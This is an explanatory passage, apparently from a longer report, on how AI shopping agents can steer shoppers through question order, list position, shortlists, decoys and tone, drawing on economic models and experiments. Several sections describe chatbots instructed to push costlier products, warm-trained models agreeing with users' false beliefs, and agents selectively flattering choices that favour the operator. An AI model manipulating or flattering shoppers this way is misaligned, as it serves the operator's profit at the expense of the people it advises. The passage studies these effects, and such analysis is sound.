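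Suppose the agent always offers product 1 first, and a shopper values the four products at 1, 4, 1 and 8. The overall average is 3.5, so the operator could have sold product 2, on which it earns 8, by offering it first. Instead, the shopper turns down product 1, and the other three average 4.33. Product 2 is now below the average and can no longer be sold, so the operator sells product 4 and earns 1, an eighth of what it could have earned. A fixed policy that opens with any other question does even worse, because it earns 1 instead of 10 with the original shopper.

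An operator can protect itself by choosing its first offer at random. Let pᵢ be the chance that it offers product i first, and rᵢ the profit on product 4 divided by the profit on product i, which gives 0.1, 0.125 and 0.2 for the first three products. If product i is the most profitable one the shopper could be sold, the operator earns the full amount when it opens with i. Otherwise it may have to settle for product 4. Its guaranteed share is therefore:

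pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · rᵢ

The operator does best by making this share equal for products 1, 2 and 3, since if one were lower it could raise the worst case by offering that product more often. Product 4 needs no opening offers, because a shopper who can be sold nothing else will reach it anyway. Calling the common share g and rearranging gives pᵢ = (g − rᵢ) / (1 − rᵢ). The three chances must add up to 1, so:

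g = 1 − 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.875 + 1/0.8) = 1 − 2 / 3.504 ≈ 0.43

The operator should open with product 1 about 37% of the time, product 2 about 35% and product 3 about 29% (rounded). It can then expect at least 43% of the best achievable profit from any shopper, while the best fixed policy guarantees only 12.5%. The original shopper is one of the worst cases. They buy product 1 when the agent opens with it and product 4 otherwise, which earns the operator 0.366 · 10 + 0.634 · 1 = 4.29 on average.

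If the shopper turns down the first offer, the operator can repeat the calculation with the remaining products. If the shopper refused product 1, the operator would offer product 2 about 52% of the time and product 3 about 48%, and could count on at least 58% of the best profit still available.

For n products, the guarantee is always greater than 1/(n − 1), which is a third in this case. It comes closest to that bound when all but one of the products are equally and extremely profitable, so the operator can do no better than pick one of them at random. With 101 products, the bound is 1%. An operator that knows nothing about its customers therefore can't count on gaining much by steering them.

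### What operators know about their customers

Real operators know a good deal about their customers, which weakens the case for randomising. An operator that knows how common each kind of shopper is can work out which policy earns most on average and use it every time. For example, if most of a retailer's customers resembled the original shopper, the retailer would earn far more by always opening with product 1 than by randomising. Randomising protects against the worst case, which matters most to an operator that knows nothing about the shopper.

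In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable agent to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, so that some diners follow the advice and others ignore it. He argues that this is relevant to calls for full algorithmic transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. The model gives little support for that argument, because its shoppers don't react to anything they know about the agent. The operator could publish the agent's probabilities and lose nothing. The fragility is also a risk to the operator's profit, which regulators have no particular reason to protect.

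In other models, the operator learns about the user during the conversation. *Ads in Conversations* (2024) describes a chatbot that gradually learns whether each of two ads suits the user and chooses when to auction the ad space. It waits as long as possible if the winner pays their own bid, and holds the auction early if the winner pays the second-highest bid.

In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) model a chatbot that uses advertisers' bids to choose which question to show the user. In their example, someone searching for running shoes is equally likely to be a beginner or an expert, and to run on roads or on trails. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and the other sells road shoes for beginners. The ad space is worth $15 if the chatbot asks nothing. It is worth $20.25 on average if the chatbot suggests "I am an experienced trail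 runner", and $24 if it suggests "I am looking for trail running shoes", so the chatbot shows the second suggestion.

This is the value-of-information reasoning a helpful agent would use, except that it counts the advertisers' gain and not the shopper's. The two gains may coincide, since a trail runner probably wants to see trail shoes. Bhawalkar and Wang, who work at Google Research, include a caveat much like the one in *Controlling the Conversation*. They also note that most popular search engines have policies against using commercial interests to choose the queries they suggest.

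### Shoppers who can leave and products they never see

So far the shopper has had to buy something. Banchio and colleagues also consider a shopper who leaves if every group on offer looks worse than their alternative elsewhere. The operator's new worst case is a shopper who wants only one of the products and leaves if they don't see it by itself in the first question.

The operator's best response is sometimes to show a list, meaning at least three options, one or more of which is a single product. With the profits above, it would open with product 1 about 26% of the time, product 2 about 24% and product 3 about 17%. The remaining third of the time, it could list all four products and let the shopper choose. The operator's guarantee falls from 43% to 33%. The original shopper now gets product 4 about 74% of the time, up from 63%, provided their alternative is poor enough for them to stay.

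By contrast, if the shopper has nowhere else to go and doesn't know that the operator is hiding products, the operator can show only product 1. The shopper buys it even if it is worth less to them than the average, so the floor disappears. But if shoppers can tell how good the hidden products are on average, and will leave when that average beats everything on display, hiding products never helps the operator.

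Much therefore depends on what shoppers know about products outside the agent's shortlist, and a shopper who lets the agent choose and pay has little chance to learn about them.

### What "no regret" leaves out

Banchio and colleagues point out that their shopper never has reason to regret picking one group over another. The group the shopper picks has an average at least as high as those of the groups they passed over, and when the agent divides that group again, at least one part has an average at least as high as the whole group's.

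This compares groups rather than individual products. The original shopper turned down "something else" because the products in it averaged 4.67, and has no regret in the model's sense. But one of those products was worth 9, and the shopper would presumably regret the choice after learning this.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose a shopper values product 4 at 9, product 1 at 3 and the other two at 0. The question "Product 1, or something else?" is then a tie, because the other three products have an average value of 3. The operator can therefore sell product 1, and the shopper gets a third of the value of product 4. With 101 products, the shopper could get as little as a hundredth of the best product's value. The no-regret property would hold in both cases.

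The property also doesn't predict how people will feel. In the basic model, the operator should present its products one at a time. *Eternal Quest for the Best* (Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar, 2013) found in a series of laboratory and field experiments that people who saw options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, than people who saw them all at once.

### How people judge a group of products

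The example works only because the shopper judges "something else" by its average. Someone who judged each group by its best product would reach product 4 no matter what the agent asked.

The effect of the questions also depends on whether the shopper averages the values in a group or adds them up. Hauser's *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986) analyses how the order of decisions affects choices in several standard models. In the simplest, the chance of choosing a product is proportional to its value, and the chance of choosing a group is the sum of the chances of its members. This shopper would then buy product 1 with probability 5/19, or 26%, and product 4 with probability 9/19, or 47%, however the agent grouped the products, so the questions would have no effect.

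Hauser also suggested that familiarity affects how people choose. A tourist looking for a restaurant might pick a price range and then a cuisine, whereas a resident might compare the best Chinese restaurant with the best American one. If that's right, *Controlling the Conversation* describes tourists better than residents, and shopping agents could more easily steer people who are new to a product category.

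There is good evidence that grouping affects real choices, though apparently not because people take averages. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked 299 people to choose from menus of films, books, magazines and charities, and some of them received what they chose. Each menu named six items, with three on separate lines and the other three together on one line. People chose items from a given category 36 percentage points more often when the menu listed them separately. For example, 79% chose a behavioural science book when those books had their own lines, compared with 32% when they shared one.

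These people could read every option, so they didn't need to judge a group by its average. They seem to have taken a separate line as a sign that an item was popular. In a later experiment, the effect shrank from 41 points to 29 when people estimated each category's popularity before seeing the menu. This resembles the idea that shoppers treat an agent's question as a hint. Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood offer another explanation in *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*, which is that people mostly compare items within a group, and that comparing options that each have real drawbacks makes all of them less attractive.

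Offering a product by itself may make it more appealing. An operator could then sell some products worth less than the average, which is impossible in the model.

Kahn and Lehmann's *Modeling Choice Among Assortments*, however, supports a model in which people value the flexibility of a group as well as the items in it when they will choose from it later and are unsure what they will want. If the original shopper gave "something else" a bonus of just over a third of a point for keeping their options open, they would turn down product 1. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that the pull of the single item is usually stronger when people choose on the spot, but they tested written menus, not conversations.

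### Shoppers who look ahead

The shopper in the model also considers only the current question. A shopper who looked ahead would realise that the average never falls, so turning down product 1 must lead to something worth at least 4.67. They would lose at most a third of a point and might gain much more. In this case they would end up with product 4 whatever the agent asked next.

Looking ahead takes effort, though, and every refusal brings another question. The model doesn't count the effort of answering it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies a related contest, between an algorithm and users who don't always act in their own interests. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they really want, but otherwise the algorithm steers them. How far they must look depends on the type of user. The paper also finds that letting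 users put effort into signalling their interests can make it easier for them to steer the algorithm. With a shopping agent, a shopper might send such a signal by repeatedly saying "show me something else" after a reasonable first offer.

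## How the order and selection of products shift choice

After asking its questions, an agent has to decide which products to show and in what order. In the formal model above, the operator does best by naming products one at a time, but most shopping agents show a few together so the shopper can compare them. Even then, a product's place in the list can change how many people choose it, which is called the position effect. Shoppers may never consider a product that is left off the list.

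### Why place in a list matters

Shoppers who read a list from the top may stop at the first pair of headphones that seems good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This saves effort, but they may miss a better pair further down.

Shoppers may also read a high rank as a sign of quality, as they do with search engines. In a 2007 eye-tracking study, Bing Pan and co-authors reversed the order of Google's results, so that the tenth result came first. People still looked most at the top two positions, although less than when the order was unchanged. They seem to have noticed that the top results were a poor match but still trusted the ranking to some extent.

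Trusting an agent's ranking is often reasonable. If the agent ranks products by how well they fit the shopper's answers, a shopper who picks the top one saves time and loses little. If the operator ranks by profit margin instead, that shopper pays more or gets a worse product, and may not be able to tell from the list how it was ranked.

People remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. This should affect choice most when shoppers can't look back, such as when Alexa reads out several options. It favours products at both ends of the list, whereas stopping early and trusting the ranking favour those at the top.

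### Adding position to the choice model

The weighted sum used earlier gives each product a value, and the examples so far assumed that the shopper always buys the product with the higher one. Real shoppers are less consistent. The logit model, a standard tool in research on consumer choice, turns values into probabilities, and it can include a bonus for position:

P(i) = exp(U(i) + b · f(i)) / Σⱼ exp(U(j) + b · f(j))

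Here P(i) is the chance that the shopper chooses product i, and U(i) is its value. f(i) is 1 if the product comes first in the list and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the bonus. With equal weights, headphones B are worth 7.33 and headphones A are worth 6.0, so B leads by 1.33 points. For illustration, suppose that coming first is worth 1 point:

| | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
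|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 21% | 79% |
| A listed first | 42% | 58% |
| B listed first | 9% | 91% |

If the operator earns £20 on A and £10 on B, as before, listing A first instead of B raises its average profit per sale from £10.88 to £14.17. The shopper's weights and everything the agent says about the products are the same in both cases.

The bonus for being listed first matters most when products are close in value. If product B led product A by 4 points, listing A first would only cut B's share from 98% to 95%. An operator that wants to steer shoppers through order alone therefore needs products they value about equally, which a good shortlist tends to contain.

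### What order does to human shoppers

Position effects are hard to measure on a real shopping site, because sites tend to put good products at the top and those products would sell well anyway. Raluca Ursu's 2018 study avoided this problem by using Expedia searches that showed hotels in random order. A hotel's rank changed how likely people were to click on it, but not which of the clicked hotels they booked. Order therefore seems to have influenced bookings by changing which hotels people looked at.

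A controlled experiment in Israel supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed 858 people a copy of a booking site with ten four-star hotels in Tel Aviv, all with similar prices and review scores. Across ten versions of the page, each hotel appeared once in every position.

The hotels in the top three places on the list each received about 13% of the choices, compared with the 10% expected if position made no difference. The fifth and sixth places received 6% and 6.6%, and hotels near the bottom were chosen more often than those in the middle. When asked what had influenced them, participants mentioned things like photos, prices and reviews, but nobody mentioned the order.

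People opened the detailed pages of 3.6 hotels on average. They chose 21% of the hotels whose pages they opened and 3.5% of the others. People presumably open the pages of hotels they already like, so this difference alone doesn't show that opening a page leads to a choice. But people also opened the pages of hotels in the middle of the list least often, which fits Ursu's finding. The participants weren't spending their own money, though those who rushed showed no stronger position effect than those who took their time.

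The layout may determine which positions shoppers choose most often. Studies that find an advantage for the middle mostly used horizontal displays, such as a shelf of chewing gum, whereas studies of vertical lists mostly find an advantage for the top, the bottom or both. Shoppers might therefore choose different products when a chatbot lists them down the screen than when it shows them in a row.

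The order of features within a comparison also matters. In Felfernig and colleagues' tent study, the most popular tent was the best on waterproofing and insect protection. When the comparison page listed waterproofing first and insect protection third, 74% chose that tent. When it listed waterproofing last and insect protection eighth, 62% did. So an agent could favour a product without moving it up the list, by starting every description with the feature on which that product does best.

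In one study, the order of titles made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people browse 150 films, books or podcasts and pick between 10 and 15. The titles appeared either in random order or as sorted by ChatGPT, with or without information about the person. But people were filling a long list from a large catalogue, so they had little reason to stop after the first few titles. The study's measures of variety also don't rule out an effect on which titles people picked.

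None of these studies tested a conversation with an agent. One arm of an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, covered in a later section, comes closer because it favoured sponsored products through placement alone.

### Whether a decoy helps to sell the product next to it

An operator could also try to steer shoppers by adding a product it doesn't expect anyone to buy. Suppose it adds headphones C, which score 8 for sound, 5 for battery and 3 for price. A is at least as good as C on every feature and better on two, while B has worse sound than C. C is then a decoy for A, since it makes A look good by comparison.

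In the logit model, adding a decoy can't raise another product's share. Adding C, which has a value of 5.33, lowers A's share from 21% to 19% and B's from 79% to 71%. But in many laboratory experiments, adding a decoy has raised the share of the product it resembles, which psychologists call the attraction effect. One explanation is that people have an easy reason to choose A when it is clearly better than C.

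Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, tested the attraction effect on a working flight-search site. The site recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight at the top of its results. In some searches the researchers added a decoy, such as a flight that cost more than the cheapest one and was no faster, but was cheaper than the fastest. Across more than 140,000 searches, the decoy did not generally raise the share of users who booked, or shift their choices towards the flight it resembled.

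The result did not depend on how many options people saw, how similar the two main flights were, how much money was at stake, or whether people used a phone or a computer. Rafai and colleagues note that decoys work less well when people have firm preferences, and when it is hard to see that one option beats another. Both conditions are likely in a flight search, because people may know when they need to arrive, and real itineraries differ in many ways besides price and duration. Laboratory participants, by contrast, often see only two numbers per option and have to choose one of the options.

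A shopping agent could make the comparison easier to see by telling the shopper that C costs more than A and sounds worse. That might restore the effect, but we can't tell from the flight experiment. For now, there is much better evidence that operators can steer people by reordering real options than by adding bad ones.

When the buyer is itself a model, a decoy might backfire. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev sorted short texts into categories, and an added category drew probability away from the one it resembled. If Jev treated headphones the same way, adding C would lower A's probability more than B's.

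### The list the model reads

Product order can affect a choice made through a shopping agent at two points. The agent's language model reads a list of candidates in the order the catalogue or search results supply them, and may favour products in certain positions. The shopper then reads the agent's answer and may do the same. If the agent also makes the purchase, only the model's response to order matters.

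Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured the model's part with a mock shop. It showed eight products at a time in two rows of four, in categories such as staplers and washing machines. The researchers shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random. They then fitted a logit model with position terms, much like the one above, to the choices of three models released in 2025:

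| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| Favoured columns | Second and third | First | Third and fourth |
| Price rise that cancels out a move to the top row | Roughly 100% | Roughly 100% | About 17% |
| Penalty for a "Sponsored" label | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The illustrative bonus of 1 point is therefore close to what two of these models give products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its selection rate about fivefold, from 4.5%. Moving it to the top left corner raised the rate by only half as much. All three models penalized sponsored products, but by less than they favored the top row, so buying a place there would still make an advertiser's product more likely to be chosen.

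The position effects remained when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page, although Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured the third place instead of the first. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, so a retailer that had corrected for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

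Other tests have found smaller effects for some models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, models chose between two products with matching specifications. GPT-4o, released in 2024, picked the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the descriptions gave it little basis for choosing. Jev picked the first in 60.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did so about 97% of the time, so the order almost entirely determined its choice in these trials.

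In the same audit, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the product's price for models that were highly sensitive to price. This effect is much smaller than the doubling in the mock shop, probably because of the products being compared. A small saving is enough to decide between two pairs of headphones that match in everything but price. When eight products differ in many ways, no single feature is likely to decide the choice, so position can have more influence.

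The direction of the order effect can also change with how the products are presented. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models compared two product pages in separate browser tabs and put one product in the cart. When both products had the same rating, most models favoured the one they viewed second. GPT-4o was 26.5 percentage points less likely to choose the product it viewed first, although it leans towards the first when it reads two product cards in a single prompt.

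Cherep and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people and concluded that models are more easily swayed than humans, but the evidence for this is thin when it comes to order. On ordinary product pairs, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it viewed first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. People were 4 points more likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 13 of the 17 models also showed no significant effect on those pairs. Large effects became common only when the researchers matched the products' ratings or prices, and the human participants never saw the matched pairs.

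Newer work suggests that people may be more swayed by list order than models are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models and people choose songs from randomly ordered lists. Position bias was low for most models and higher for people.

Two other tests also found that list position had a modest effect on average. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended hotels listed second to fifth between 2.1 and 3.7 points less often than the hotel listed first. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), product details such as rating and price explained 82.4% of the variation in how models ranked products, and list position explained 6.5%.

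These results suggest that position has little effect on most models' choices when products clearly differ, but a large effect on a few models or when products are nearly tied. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. Apart from Jev, the models named here date from 2024 or 2025, so their exact biases may not carry over to the agents in use in late 2026. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) adds that in most research on AI product advice, researchers send their own queries directly to a model rather than through the apps consumers use.

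A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that A and B are equally good and the catalogue lists A first. An agent with GPT-4o's lean in the uninformative trials puts A at the top of its answer 65% of the time. With a 1-point bonus, the shopper picks whichever product is at the top 73% of the time. A's selection rate is then:

0.65 · 0.73 + 0.35 · 0.27 ≈ 57%

If the agent bought the headphones itself, it would select A 65% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, A's selection rate would be 97% if the agent bought the headphones and 72% if the shopper made the final choice. Letting the shopper choose therefore weakens the effect of the catalogue's order, but adds a bias towards products at the top of the agent's answer.

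### From a page of products to one or three

Leaving a product out steers shoppers more strongly than moving it down the list. In the headphones example, listing A first raises its share from 21% to 42%. If the agent leaves B out, everyone who buys from the shortlist buys A.

Shoppers already narrow long lists themselves, as the people who opened 3.6 of ten hotel pages did. An agent that shows three products does much of this narrowing for them, using criteria they may not know. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) notes that a language model can put together its own set of brands in response to a request. Nobody has chosen those brands in advance, and the shopper has no shelf or search ranking to compare them with.

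The choice of model can change which products sell. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Among staplers, no model ever picked certain brands.

#### Whether people go to the product the agent names

People often look at the products an assistant names. Iannelli and Ai's November 2026 browsing study covers days when someone opened a product page at a store that an assistant had mentioned together with a specific product. On 44% of those days, the shopper viewed a product from the answer they had received. When the researchers substituted a similar answer that the assistant had given to someone else, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The rates for an earlier five-month period were almost the same, at 42% and 1.2%.

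Searches for the product's name rose from 0.4 to 9.3 per 100 answers, and half of the first visits to the store came within 19 minutes. Answers that quoted a price led to more visits to the named product than answers that didn't. Naming several products instead of one made no detectable difference.

Two checks make it less likely that most of these shoppers already wanted the product. Shoppers had named only 8% of the matching products earlier in the conversation. They were also no more likely to have viewed the recommended product in the previous week than a product they visited on an ordinary day. However, the researchers did not randomise what the assistants recommended.

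Some people kept searching after the assistant answered. They viewed two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits. Visits to products that the assistant hadn't named also rose, from 1.4 to at least 2.6 per 100 answers. A shortlist therefore strongly influences where people start, but the store's own pages can still change their minds if they go on to visit it.

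#### Less varied choices

Language models tend to pick whatever is most likely, which often means whatever is most popular. Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, using data from 1,000 people. Without information about the user, it chose more popular pages than random selection would have. When given a profile of the user, it did this much less, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics.

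In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, the generic agent again chose titles that were far more popular than those people chose. The personalised agent's choices were more unusual than people's, but less varied than the generic agent's. It seems to have identified what was distinctive about each person's taste and then repeatedly chosen titles that matched it.

Variety hardly matters to someone buying one pair of headphones. It matters more for books, clothes or food, because people buy them repeatedly and may discover new tastes by trying things. An agent that keeps choosing products to match a person's existing tastes makes such discoveries less likely, and its records will then make its choices seem accurate.

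#### How an accurate shortlist can leave someone worse off

The shoppers in Guo and colleagues' model who switch to a middling product do so even though the assistant ranks every product correctly. What stands out to them is whichever of price or quality differs more, in proportion, between the two products shown. The following prices are made up to show how this works:

| | Worth to the shopper | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant |
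|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair | £200 | £100 | £95 |
| Middle pair | £150 | Not shown | £60 |
| Cheap pair | £80 | £35 | £30 |

Suppose that when price stands out, the shopper counts only 60% of any difference in quality. Without the assistant, they see the best pair and the cheap pair. The best pair is worth £120 more to them, but they count this as only £72. That is still more than the extra £65 it costs, so they buy it. They gain £100, because the pair is worth £200 to them and costs £100.

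The assistant can also find the middle pair. It correctly ranks the best pair first, with a gain of £105, and the middle pair second, with a gain of £90, and shows both. The best pair is now worth £50 more than the alternative and costs £35 more, but the £50 difference feels like only £30, so the shopper switches to the middle pair. Their gain of £90 is £10 less than before, even though the assistant showed them the best pair at a lower price.

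The assistant in the model ignores what the operator earns, so nobody has steered this shopper for profit. In the version where the platform sells only the best product and the cheap one, the platform loses money by offering the assistant, while consumers as a whole gain because many pay less or find something better. The model shows that accurate rankings can harm some shoppers, but it doesn't show how common this is.

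An agent that chose the best product would avoid the mistake, since the shopper would never compare the two. At the prices above, the shopper would gain £105. However, sellers in the model adjust their prices in response to the agent. Shoppers who compare products themselves undervalue quality, which forces sellers to keep prices down. An agent that gives quality its full value removes some of that pressure, so prices can rise and some shoppers can end up worse off.

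The flight experiment gives some reason to doubt that such losses are common. Guo and colleagues rely on a theory that also predicts decoy effects, but decoys made no general difference to people choosing real flights. A shopper with a firm idea of what good sound is worth to them would be less likely to switch just because the second product on the shortlist had changed.

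## How tone and description change the way products are judged

An agent describing its shortlist could write that headphones A turn a noisy train into a concert hall, or that they block engine noise well but need charging often. Both descriptions might be fair, but the first will probably make more people want A.

### The parts of tone

An operator can adjust several parts of an agent's tone more or less separately. The examples below are invented. The last column lists what people usually expect, which the evidence doesn't always support.

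| Part of tone | Example | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "Train noise is the worst. Let's fix that." | Trust in the agent |
| Enthusiasm | "You'll love how these sound." | The product's perceived score |
| Confidence | "This is the right pair for you." | The perceived score and the wish to go on comparing |
| Flattery | "You clearly have a good ear." | Trust in the agent and in one's own first idea |
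| Urgency | "This price may not last." | The wish to go on comparing |
| Uneven treatment | A paragraph of praise for A, two caveats for B | The gap between the products' perceived scores |

An agent can treat products unevenly without using emotional language. Suppose the praise raises each of A's three scores by half a point in the shopper's mind, and the caveats lower each of B's by the same amount. With equal weights, A rises from 6.0 to 6.5 and B falls from 7.33 to 6.83. In the logit model used earlier, A's chance of being chosen doubles from 21% to 42%, the same increase it got from being listed first. If the agent also lists A first, A's chance rises to 66%.

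Researchers find it hard to vary one part of tone without changing the others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addressed this by comparing chatbots that had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. One affirmed them, for example, while another stayed neutral. A shopping experiment could likewise keep the shortlist and the facts the same and change only the agent's enthusiasm.

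### An experiment with real purchases

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people a €15 budget to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched. Those with the steering version spent the most, over €1 more on average, or about 7% of the budget. The products they bought had similar Amazon user ratings to everyone else's, and Zac and Gal conclude that chatbots raised spending without improving quality. But ratings are a rough measure of quality. Buyers may judge a €14 shirt more strictly than an €8 one, so a better shirt could have the same rating.

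Chatbot users also reported lower trust than people who searched, and found the task more difficult. They spent more despite trusting less, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a friendly tone sells by making people trust the agent. The lower trust also suggests that some of them were at least wary, although Zac and Gal write that participants did not detect the manipulation.

The researchers give two reasons for the extra spending. First, Amazon's own search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often charge more for the name. Second, the chatbots with steering instructions used slightly more positive and emotionally engaging language. One told a shopper looking for a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one would last longer and "might save you in the long run".

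The experiment can't separate the effect of which shirts the chatbot named from the effect of how it described them, because the instruction to steer could change both. People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, which had no such instruction, also spent more, so the shift towards known brands may account for much of the effect. But tone may have contributed there too, since ordinary chatbots have a tone of their own and a search page has almost none. The line about saving money also combines tone with a claim about how long the shirt will last.

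A cleaner design would show everyone the same three T-shirts and vary only the descriptions, then vary the brands while keeping the descriptions equally warm. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, comes closer to this design by comparing agents that argue for sponsored products with one that only places them first.

### Descriptions that are rosier than the reviews

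There is some evidence that wording affects how people judge a product even when the product stays the same. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had people read either a product review or a chatbot's summary of it. Those who read the summary were 32% more likely to say they would buy the product, according to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*. The language models often added a positive spin to the reviews.

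A shift towards well-known brands can't explain this result. However, a summary can leave out complaints, which changes the information a reader gets as well as the tone. The participants only said what they would buy. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users* notes that the models included GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the work appeared in December 2025.

An agent that praises every product equally doesn't necessarily change which one the shopper prefers. Raising all of A's and B's scores by half a point still leaves B 1.33 points ahead. The shopper may buy sooner, or buy something instead of nothing, but they have no new reason to switch to A unless the agent treats the two products differently.

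### Warmth and cheerfulness

Shoppers often find chatbots impersonal (Sidlauskiene, Joye and Auruskeviciene, 2023), so operators have a reason to make their agents friendly. But *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) reports three laboratory experiments on customer service in which expressing positive emotion improved customers' ratings of the service less when it came from a chatbot than from a human employee.

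Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) explains the result in its title with two opposing effects. Cheerfulness can be contagious, so a customer may feel better after a cheerful reply. But customers don't expect a machine to have feelings, so a chatbot that is delighted to help can strike them as wrong. The balance depends on what kind of relationship a customer expects. A business usually doesn't know this in advance, so a cheerful chatbot could leave a customer unhappy.

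The researchers ran these experiments in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. That was before ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may find a cheerful one less surprising. The experiments also measured how customers rated the service, which may differ from how they judge a product. For example, a shopper could find an agent's cheerfulness irritating and still think more highly of a pair of headphones.

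In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied product recommendations by voice assistants and suggest letting users choose the voice's tone, age and gender. This would give shoppers some control over the voice, which the operator would otherwise pick, although they might choose the one they find most persuasive.

#### Warm models make more mistakes

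Warmth can also change what an agent tells the shopper. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, making them warmer while keeping their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

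The warm models were wrong more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold and direct. These did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

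Suppose a shopper writes, "These are waterproof, aren't they?" about headphones that can only take light rain. If the pattern carries over to shopping, a warm agent would be more likely to agree. An operator that only wanted a friendlier voice could then get an agent that confirms customers' mistakes, including some that help sell the product.

None of the test questions in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were about products, and the models date from 2024. An operator is also more likely to ask for warmth in written instructions than to retrain a model. When the researchers gave two models such instructions, they found effects similar to those of retraining, but weaker and less consistent.

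### Flattery

Talking to an AI adviser weakened people's existing leanings in an experiment on whether an agent's praise for shoppers' choices makes them surer of what they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected the conversation to strengthen those leanings.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked about 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, from a set of thirty. Most were about things like investing, forecasting or sharing money with a stranger, but one was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes.

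The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, tending to flatter people and agree with them. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. The other 38% of considerations and the facts the chatbot supplied seem to have been enough to moderate their choices.

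The researchers also tested a version instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. It brought people's views together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than no conversation did. People found this version less useful and enjoyable, so an operator that increased the flattery might annoy its customers without gaining much.

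Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to a certain amount of flattery from chatbots and discount it, so only flattery beyond that amount has much effect. They also looked for signs that praise made unwelcome information easier to accept, and found none.

This is good news for shoppers, but the chatbots in the experiment had nothing to sell and supported whichever side the person leaned towards. A shopping agent whose operator prefers to sell headphones A could praise a shopper's judgement when they lean towards A and bring up drawbacks when they lean towards B. Shoppers who discount general friendliness would not correct for this unless they knew which product the operator preferred. Someone who leaned towards A from the start would see only the praise and have nothing to compare it with.

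### Urgency and the shopper who is about to leave

Urgency influences when shoppers stop comparing products. Shops usually create it by claiming that the stock or the offer is running out, which is a well-known dark pattern when the claim is false. Unlike a countdown timer on a web page, a conversational agent can also respond when a shopper says they want to think about it.

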